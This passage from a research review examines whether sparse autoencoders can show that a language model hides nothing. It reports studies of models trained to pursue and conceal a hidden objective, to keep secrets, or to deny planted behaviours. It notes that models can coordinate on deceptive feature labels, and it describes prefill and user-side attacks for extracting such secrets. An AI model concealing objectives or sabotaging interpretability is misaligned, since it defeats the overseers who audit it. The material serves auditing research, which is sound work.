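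Many of the unshared latents were as interpretable as the shared ones. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the closest latent in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore lack an interpretable latent purely because of its starting weights.

Agreement depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Agreement was higher for older SAEs, which penalise total activation, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that kind found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased agreement, but more latents reduced it, and the first premise seems to require much larger dictionaries. Public releases can also give a misleading impression of agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team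 told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope had started from the same seed.

One response is to trust only the latents that reappear across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an independent run will find a latent similar to a given one. Stable latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable latents have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns.

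But unstable latents aren't simply noise, because several can together cover a small region of the activation space that every run finds but divides differently. The vector (2, 2) can likewise be split along different pairs of directions. In an artificial example with known features, SAEs reliably recovered such regions but not the individual features.

Filtering by stability is a good way to choose latents for most research, but it could make a search for hidden content worse. A secret trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, is a rare surface pattern, so the filter might remove a latent for it. Unstable latents have a small effect on average, but that is weak evidence about a latent that matters only when the trigger appears.

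### Random baselines

Developers usually judge dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations and how readable their latents are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether these scores can distinguish a dictionary of true features from a partly random one.

They first built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as they seem to be in real models. They then trained four current kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct number active. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

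Making every feature equally common didn't help the first three SAEs. One of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the features, but the other SAEs reached a similar reconstruction score without finding them.

In the version of the test with common and rare features, an inspector who understood every latent in one of the three weaker dictionaries would still find no latent matching over 90% of the features. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in real models, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. That isn't certain, but the test shows that a dictionary can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most of the features.

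Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team used random baselines instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while restricting part of each SAE to random values. In one baseline the latents' directions were random and never changed. In another the encoder was random, which largely determined when each latent would activate. In the third, called soft-frozen, the directions started out random and could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison with these scores:

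| Score | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last score measures whether researchers can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

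The soft-frozen directions, which produced the 0.79 in the first row, were not fully random. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. With completely frozen directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, although the score for finding known concepts hardly changed. So the baselines don't show that trained SAEs are no better than chance, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods rather than SAEs in general.

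The criticism of the methods is by itself a serious problem for a certificate. A developer could not establish the third premise by showing that a dictionary has readable labels and good reconstruction, because a dictionary whose features were kept close to random directions could also have both.

### When an SAE can recover true features

Mathematical results can show what an SAE would find under ideal conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact solution for an SAE trained on features in superposition and concludes that the SAE generally fails to recover all the true features unless they are extremely sparse. The 2025 version of the paper describes failures in which features shrink or vanish. If the features are sparse enough, the best solution is unique and recovers all of them.

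Sparser features are easier to recover. If only one feature were ever present at a time, every activation would point along that feature's direction, and an SAE could learn the directions directly from the data. With a hundred present at once, each activation is a sum that the SAE has to separate into its parts. Cui and colleagues also propose giving more weight to parts of the reconstruction that reflect the true features, which made latents easier to interpret in their experiments. But nobody knows how sparse the features of a production model are, so an inspector can't check whether the condition for full recovery holds.

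The design of an SAE also limits what it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design depends on assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. SAEs in which a latent activates above a threshold, including the Gemma Scope ones, are built on the assumption that a flat boundary separates activations that contain a concept from those that don't. If a concept is present only when the activation's value along some direction is between 1 and 2, a latent that switches on above 1 will find these cases but will also fire at 3, so no single latent of this kind matches the concept.

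An earlier version of *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) explains that TopK SAEs rely on the angles between activations and on every concept taking up the same number of dimensions. An SAE with five active latents has too many for a concept that lies along one direction and too few for a concept that varies in ten. Hindupur and colleagues found, in toy models and in experiments with real activations, that SAEs failed to recover concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions. A new SAE designed for concepts with different numbers of dimensions and curved boundaries found some that the others had missed.

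Trying another SAE design can reveal something new, but to certify that a model has no hidden content, an inspector would have to show that any such content has a shape their SAE can detect. Training more SAEs of the same design wouldn't help, because they would all miss the same shapes. Newer designs may still share assumptions with older ones, such as that concepts are directions, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) identifies as an assumption of standard SAEs.

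### Better dictionaries

Some of these problems have partial solutions. The best-known one for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents, then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. A small group might contain a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". The "starts with S" latent then has to activate on "short" too, because no other latent in the group can represent the word's first letter.

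In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE absorbed the general features in a toy model, while a Matryoshka SAE did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that tests on Gemma 2 also found much less absorption and splitting, but that nesting doesn't ensure that separate runs find the same latents. *HiPACE* (2026) gives the method some mathematical support, but its argument needs the extra assumption that the first latent lines up with the general feature. A Matryoshka SAE was also one of the three that recovered less than a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

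Archetypal SAEs are designed to make training runs agree. They require each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which limits how much the starting weights can affect the result. However, two runs could agree because they share this restriction rather than because they have found the model's own units.

### Evidence for atomic features

The strongest recent defence of the third premise is a theory in which true units exist and larger SAEs gradually find them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds every representation from at most *K* of its *M* features. They prove that these features are then unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than *K* features at a time. They also prove that a dictionary with fewer than *M* features in total must sometimes use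 at least 2*K* at once.

The proof assumes that features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. The coloured shapes break this assumption because no shape is both a circle and a square, so they don't contradict the proof. If the strengths of blue and square also varied separately, a single "blue square" latent couldn't represent a strong blue with a weak square.

A second theorem covers the realistic case, where an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and reconstructs activations only approximately. If training gets reasonably close to the optimum and researchers choose a suitable number of active latents, the dictionary will contain the most common features. Larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. A third theorem extends the result to general features that are always present when more specific ones are.

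Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, gave at most 15% overlap, so similar data alone doesn't explain the SAE result.

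The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting as dictionaries grow will return in still larger ones. In one example from the experiments, a latent for words starting with "a" covered nearly all of them in the smallest dictionary and far fewer in a medium-sized one, but the largest dictionaries recovered the general concept well. Allowing more active latents in the smaller dictionaries removed the dip. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting that earlier studies saw.

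These results seriously challenge the view that latents are arbitrary. They conflict less with the results on random seeds than they appear to, because Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents that fired most often tended to reappear in every run. Small dictionaries consist mostly of common features, which are similar across runs. Runs differ most in large dictionaries and among rare latents, where an inspector would have to look for a hidden trigger.

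It is also unclear which latents are the real units. Leask and colleagues divide latents from a large dictionary into pieces that resemble latents from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, dividing a "transform" latent from a small dictionary into latents from a large one, including those for electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Almost any direction is roughly a sum of others if there are enough to choose from, so a good decomposition doesn't show which dictionary's latents are atomic. To identify the units, researchers would also need to know which directions the model's later layers use separately.

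*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) provides contrary evidence. Plascencia generated artificial 64-dimensional activations from 256 known features and counted a feature as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of 200 SAEs recovered all the features, nor did any of 3,300 others trained with a more common method, although a third of those 3,300 had too few latents to do so. In every setting, the first 200 recovered an average of at most 3.6% of the features, despite nearly perfect reconstruction. Doubling the training length in one setting made almost no difference.

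This clearly shows that near-perfect reconstruction doesn't imply recovery, but it is weak evidence about the SAEs that developers use. Plascencia tested only the oldest design, and between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on an average input, which is 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 out of millions were active. The study also doesn't refute Peng and colleagues, whose theorems cover only suitably sparse dictionaries. But it shows that training can produce a dictionary quite different from the sparse solution that a theory describes, so a proof about sparse solutions isn't enough to certify a particular trained dictionary.

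Even if every latent in a dictionary were one of the model's own units, the theory of Peng and colleagues would guarantee recovery of only the most common features. If the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−1.5, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the cube root of the number of latents, so guaranteeing ten times as many features would take a thousand times as many latents. Their simulations recovered far more features than the theory guarantees, and they expect that better proofs are possible. But more common features would still be recovered first, and a feature that is active only on a rare trigger would be among the last.

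## What an inactive or harmless-looking feature shows

The fourth premise is that a latent's label accurately describes what it responds to, and that the latent is inactive only when that content is absent, in deployment as well as in testing. An inspector relies on this premise when they clear most latents because the labels look harmless, and when they clear the alarming ones, such as a latent for sabotage, because those stay inactive during the tests. Both steps can fail even if the dictionary is complete and its latents are the model's own units, because the inspector still has to work out what each latent responds to and whether it responds every time.

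### Specificity and sensitivity

Anthropic's July 2024 research notes define two kinds of reliability. Specificity is the probability that a concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. (In medicine, "specificity" usually means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test clears.)

A latent can have one without the other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts involve deception, and two latents both have the label "deception":

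| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts on which it fires | 20 | 99 |
| Deceptive texts on which it is silent | 80 | 1 |
| Other texts on which it fires | 0 | 300 |
| Other texts on which it is silent | 9,900 | 9,600 |
| Specificity | 100% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 99% |
| Chance of deception when it is silent | 0.8% | 0.01% |

A latent's inactivity is strong evidence that content is absent only if the latent is sensitive, meaning that it activates on nearly all texts with that content. Most of the published evidence about latents concerns specificity instead. Every text that activates latent A is deceptive, but A misses most deceptive texts. A random text has a 1% chance of being deceptive, and this only falls to 0.8% when A is inactive. Three-quarters of the texts that activate latent B are not deceptive, yet the chance falls to 0.01% when B is inactive.

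Running more tests may not make up for low sensitivity, because a feature's misses are unlikely to be independent. If A missed each deceptive text independently with probability 80%, the chance of it missing 50 in a row would be only about 1 in 70,000. But if A activates on deception in English and not in French, it will miss every French example, however many the inspector tries.

### Names taken from the strongest activations

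The Claude 3 Sonnet study measured specificity directly. Templeton and colleagues picked four latents with straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew roughly 1,000 activations of a latent from the SAE's training text and had Claude 3 Opus score how well each text fitted the latent's description:

- **0:** the description is irrelevant to the whole text.
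- **1:** it is only vaguely related, or relates to a part of the text away from the activating words.
- **2:** it is loosely related to the activating words, or relates to the text near them.
- **3:** it cleanly identifies the activating words.

Texts that strongly activated these latents fitted the descriptions very well, but the fit worsened as the activations weakened. The bridge latent also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent responds weakly to instructions about which hole a mechanical part goes through. Templeton and colleagues warn that these four latents are not typical of the dictionaries. They also scored a random selection of latents and found them significantly more specific than the model's neurons.

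*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post written soon after the study, objects to naming latents after their strongest activations. The median text that activates the bridge latent is irrelevant to the bridge, according to the study's own scores. The name fits only very strong activations, which make up less than 10% of the total, according to the post's rough visual estimate from the graph.

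The objection matters when choosing a threshold. The post describes a hypothetical rule that shuts a model down if its latent for code errors fires too much. A low threshold would cause many false alarms, because the latent fires weakly on things that aren't errors. A high threshold would avoid these but miss real errors that activate the latent weakly. An inspector who counts only strong activations therefore gains specificity but loses sensitivity, which is the wrong trade-off for a claim that something is absent.

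Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little and say the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. Setting weak activations to zero can also improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. A researcher who commented on the post agreed that strength matters, but pointed out that a model might represent deception through weak activations of several latents at once. Nobody has shown that this happens. The commenter noted some evidence against it for code errors, because suppressing the code-error latent made Claude 3 Sonnet treat faulty code as correct.

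### Labels that language models write and grade

A latent's harmless label is reassuring only if it is correct. Researchers usually check a label by having a language model predict the latent's activations from it, then scoring the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's claims about interpretable latents, describes this method and cites researchers who suggested in 2024 that automatic labels are only hypotheses about what a latent might represent.

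Some labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B that separates Italian places from others almost perfectly, but whose automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An inspector who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it, and one who read this label would have had no reason to look further. The same kind of error could give a latent for something dangerous a harmless-looking label.

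*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures by cause. The labelling model may miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, or a shared context, such as the topic or tone of the texts. Other failures come from the SAE. A latent may activate on texts with no common pattern, or two latents may split one concept arbitrarily. For example, each may fire on some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two groups. Each latent in such a pair looks readable by itself, so checking latents one at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

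Kim and colleagues looked for these failures among 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B by collecting three labels for each latent, written by language models from Meta, OpenAI and Google. A label is more likely to be right when the three models agree, though they may share a bias. People then judged a small number of cases, and a simple classifier extended their judgements to the rest. This is a reasonable way to decide which labels to check more closely, but the classifier still makes the final judgement for most latents. Kim and colleagues also cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, which gives some support to Grosse's worry that a capable model could sabotage the labelling.

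Automatic scores are also weak evidence of absence because they can overlook texts that the latent misses. In the tests that Kim and colleagues use, the grading model has to tell texts that activate the latent from randomly chosen texts that don't. Suppose a concept appears in one text in 10,000 and the latent fails to activate on half of those texts. A sample of 100 inactive texts then has only about a 0.5% chance of including one that the latent missed. The label could therefore get a perfect score even though the latent misses half of what the label describes.

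*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies a more demanding test by checking labels for Gemma Scope 2 latents across languages, scripts and rewordings. If a latent tracks a meaning, its label should still apply after all three changes. The paper cites a 2026 finding that gives reason for doubt. When researchers wrote a language in Latin letters instead of its own script, a largely different set of language-related latents became active. Someone who monitored only the first set could wrongly conclude that the content had changed when only the script had.

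### Measuring what a latent misses

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because it requires finding texts that contain the concept without using the latent to select them. Templeton and colleagues said they had struggled to do this rigorously. As a basic check, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in every example.

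Two months later, Anthropic tried a more systematic method. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how relevant 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each were to each of the study's four concepts. They could then count how often a latent fired on the relevant snippets. The latents did not perfectly match the loose concepts in their names. Some evidence suggested that several latents together represent a broad topic, but it was unclear whether this explained all the gaps.

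The method also needs enough relevant text. The snippets contained about 20 million tokens, which was too few to test the bridge latent because the bridge is rarely mentioned. Hidden content with a rare trigger would be much harder to test for. If the trigger appeared once in a billion tokens, a sample of that size would have about a 2% chance of containing it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated test texts instead of searching for them. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity score was the share of new texts that activated it. The language model wasn't given the latent's label, so a wrong label couldn't lower the score.

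They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance explains very little of this, because a latent that fires on 90% of such texts would fire on five or fewer of ten independent ones only about once in 600 tries. The new texts also seem to have been fair tests. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

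Most readable latents respond reliably to texts like the ones that define them, but a noticeable minority don't. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs. This is a problem for an inspector, because the first premise requires dictionaries far wider than a million latents.

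Even these scores overstate the evidence for a claim of absence. The language model wrote texts that resembled the activating ones, so a latent that fires only on deception in English would be tested mainly on more English deception and could score 100%. The study also excluded 79% of the latents sampled from the million-latent SAE, some because they stopped firing when the researchers shortened the texts and others because they fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens. A latent for a secret trigger would almost certainly fire that rarely.

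### Latents that should almost never fire

Discussing Grosse's safety case, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find latents of high concern, such as one for harmful intent, if they should hardly ever fire in innocent use. Firing so rarely would make such a latent a good alarm, but it would also deprive researchers of the evidence they normally rely on. An SAE learns a latent from activations that contain the feature, and labeling the latent requires texts that activate it. If it fires on one token in a billion, collecting the 15 texts that Tian and colleagues used would mean searching about 15 billion tokens.

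Developers could train the SAE on activations from staged misbehaviour, by prompting the model to misbehave, steering it towards misbehaviour, or running it on transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere. An SAE's training text strongly affects what it learns. The researcher who commented on the forum post had trained an SAE only on chess data, using a model adapted to chess, and all of its latents concerned chess. But a model might represent sabotage that it reads about, or acts out on request, differently from its own intention to sabotage. A latent learned from staged examples could then stay inactive during real sabotage.

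Another possibility is that a latent learned from ordinary discussion of a concept will also fire on concrete cases, so nobody needs examples of the dangerous behaviour. The Sonnet study offers the most encouraging evidence. The security latent responds to both abstract discussion and vulnerable code, and all four latents that Templeton and colleagues scored respond to relevant images. The latent for code errors fires on misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose.

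These cases show that a latent can generalise a long way, but not how often latents do, because the researchers chose them as clear examples. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 latent for the phrase "living room" that was an excellent detector in English but didn't fire at all on the French translation. Moving from abstract discussion to the model's own conduct may also be a bigger step than moving from text to images. A picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and a sentence about it share a subject, but discussing deception and deceiving someone about a software update may have little in common except the word an observer would use for both.

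Even for well-known dangers, it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has the right latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related latents that the Sonnet study lists for its smallest dictionary and looked for counterparts in the list for the largest. It found only 7, and the 15 latents without a counterpart included those for phishing, betrayal and secret surveillance. The lists weren't exhaustive, so this is only weak evidence that the largest dictionary lacked the 15, and it may well have had some of them. But an inspector working from such lists couldn't tell whether an unlisted latent was missing from the dictionary.

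Inspectors could also label a latent by forcing it on and watching what the model does, without waiting for it to fire. Templeton and colleagues tested latents this way in contexts where the latents were normally inactive. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set a latent for addition to five times its maximum, the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. In an informal note in May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Inspectors might therefore be able to use these connections to choose which of millions of latents to force on.

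Forcing a latent on seems the most promising of these approaches for labelling, because it needs no examples of the trigger. However, the dictionary must already contain the latent, and nothing in training pushes an SAE to learn the direction of a feature that is never active in its training data. The effect may also depend on context. Forcing on a latent for sabotage while the model writes a recipe might have no visible effect. Forcing any latent to ten times its maximum may also produce behaviour that never occurs at normal strengths.

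### Latents as detectors of known concepts

Researchers can count a latent's misses most easily for concepts they already have examples of. The standard comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. An ordinary (dense) probe gives a weight to every number in the activation *x*. An SAE probe uses only the activations *fⱼ*(*x*) of a small set *S* of latents:

$$\text{dense: } w \cdot x + b \qquad\qquad \text{SAE: } \sum_{j \in S} v_j\,f_j(x) + b$$

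The latents are computed from *x*, so they contain no information about the model's state that the dense probe lacks. But a probe built from meaningful units might depend less on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar inputs.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on a safety problem. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, their notes on the study, reports that dense probes performed nearly perfectly and SAE probes did worse. After this and other results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. The notes also list many false negatives among the problems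 with latents that seem interpretable, and false negatives matter most for a claim that something is absent.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or which sport an athlete plays. They built SAE probes from 16 or 128 latents, the ones whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help a researcher who always picked the method that did best on validation data. When examples were plentiful, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

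The group expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions. They cut the training examples to as few as two, shrank one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

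The "living room" latent explains one of these failures. The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, counting a tie as half. Chance is 0.5. If a latent never fires on negative examples and fires on a share *s* of the positive ones, then

$$\text{AUC} = s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s)$$

The latent's AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. If it raised no false alarms, its sensitivity would be 98% in English and 28% in French. Someone who tested it only in English would then estimate a miss rate of 2%, when the rate in French would be about 72%.

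SAE probes may have performed poorly because they read only the last token of each text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let them use every token, the SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on about 20% of a 60-task sample, up from 2%. But when the group gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement, the share fell to about 9%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group also warned that an SAE's reconstruction score may be a poor guide to how useful it is for such tasks.

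It is less clear what these comparisons imply about dictionaries. Sam Marks, who led the 2025 study of a model with a concealed objective, argued in an online exchange that they don't test whether an SAE has decomposed a model completely, because even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both probing studies, replied that a slightly worse result wouldn't have troubled him, but the gap on harmful intent was large. He took this to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because they were poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model.

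Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model might have a concept of harmful intent that differs from the benchmark's definition only in edge cases. A dense probe can fit the benchmark's definition, while a latent that faithfully tracked the model's concept would look worse. This would support the third premise, since the latent would be the model's own unit, but not the fourth. The inspector wants to rule out harmful intent as people understand it, and an inactive latent would only rule out the model's version.

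### Discovery and detection

*Position* accepts the negative results but argues that they concern the wrong task. They concern detection, in which a researcher tries to recognise a known concept, rather than discovery, in which the method has to supply a concept the researcher doesn't know in advance. An auditor might look for unknown concepts that bias a model's decisions, for example, or a medical researcher for unknown concepts that predict patients' health. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be trained for a concept that nobody has thought of. SAEs need no labels, and *Position* argues that they are especially powerful for discovery.

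Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a widely used dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the sentences it flagged were in fact ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. But the group later found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the errors, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary.

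The distinction is a good defence of SAEs as a research tool. It also explains why an inspector can't simply replace the dictionary with probes, because hidden content is often something nobody has thought to look for. But discovery supports claims that something exists. A researcher who finds one unexpected bias has learned something useful even if the SAE missed a hundred others, whereas those misses matter more than the one success to an inspector who wants to claim that a model has no hidden content.

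Marks had always treated SAEs as a rough clustering tool, but he acknowledged that many people saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", which needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He agreed that people whose hopes depended on that should now be considerably less optimistic.

Researchers have been able to count misses only for known concepts, but those results still bear on unknown ones. If a latent for "living room" fails in French, an inspector has little reason to assume that a latent for an unanticipated danger will fire whenever that danger arises. The inspector also can't check, because there are no test examples for a concept nobody has thought of. To measure how often a search for unknown content fails, someone other than the inspector has to know what is there.

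## Audits of models with something planted in them

Researchers can measure how often audits miss hidden content by planting some in a model. People or AI agents who don't know what the researchers planted search for it, and the researchers count how often the search fails. No other method gives a miss rate, because when an inspection of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Discovering hidden content later doesn't help much, because nobody can count the cases that stay hidden.

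Planted cases also test the whole argument at once, instead of one premise at a time. If inspectors using SAEs found nearly everything that researchers planted, the missing latents and reconstruction errors would matter much less, but so far they have found far less than that.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a second network that rates a language model's replies during training. Reward models have biases, so a reply can score well without being what the user wants.

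*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same model was trained. The first stage used synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor, were not. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues kept the other five as a test, and the model acted on those too, which suggests it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

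Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and they found the objective using SAEs, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behaviour. One attack from the study has the model write the user's side of a conversation, in the hope that its training in secrecy applies mainly to the assistant's side. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

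So an audit by prompting alone can miss an objective that auditors with more access find. But the fourth team's failure is weak evidence for SAEs, because the team had neither the training data nor the weights. Also, if all four teams had been equally likely to fail and exactly one did, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was this team.

### What the SAE contributed

In 2025, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic repeated the audit with AI agents instead of human teams. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper.

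A simple explanation is that the texts researchers read to interpret a latent usually come from the SAE's own training data. If that data includes the incriminating documents, reading the texts for the right latent leads researchers straight to them. The SAE may then work mainly as an elaborate way to search its training data.

That is still useful to a developer, who has the training data and may not know what to search for. But it can't support a certificate. The documents may be too rare for the SAE to learn a latent from them, or there may be no such documents, because a model can also learn an idea by combining hints from many harmless-looking texts.

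Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then reran the audit with an SAE trained only on general text. The agents' reports cited latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the concept that connected them. Adding the SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success rate in any configuration.

### Secrets that a model won't state

The remaining benchmarks compare SAEs with simpler tools, both white-box (which read or change the model's internals) and black-box (which use only its inputs and outputs).

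Cywiński and colleagues compared both sorts on three kinds of secret. The first section described two of them, the user's gender and the Base64 instruction. In the third, called Taboo, Gemma 2 gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The auditor is a small language model that receives one exchange with the audited model and the output of one tool, then guesses the secret. It gets one guess, or five for the Base64 instruction.

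In ordinary exchanges, the model uses its secret, for example by giving a hint. SAEs helped the auditor in most of these settings, as did the logit lens, an older method that converts a middle layer's activations into the words they most favour. As a control, the auditor was given the same kind of information from the original models, before the secrets were added. This didn't help, except slightly with Base64, which the original Llama could already partly decode. The trained models' internals therefore contained the secrets in a form that a small auditor could use. Lists of words worked better than written descriptions of latents, which tended to be broader.

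In direct exchanges, the model is asked for its secret and usually refuses to reveal it. The most effective black-box method was the prefill attack. The auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefill attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and Base64 secrets. SAEs helped less. For Taboo, almost nothing worked at first, but prefilling did noticeably better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

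The group's explanation for the weaker white-box results is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so on many refusals the secret isn't in the activations at all. An inspector who asked a model about its goals and saw no suspicious latents would therefore learn little, even with a perfect dictionary. The inspector would first need a prompt on which the model uses the secret.

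### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed, so the group also trained them not to. The milder method used example replies that don't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

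An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
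| Prefilling, many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Without this help, those tools did no better than chatting. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

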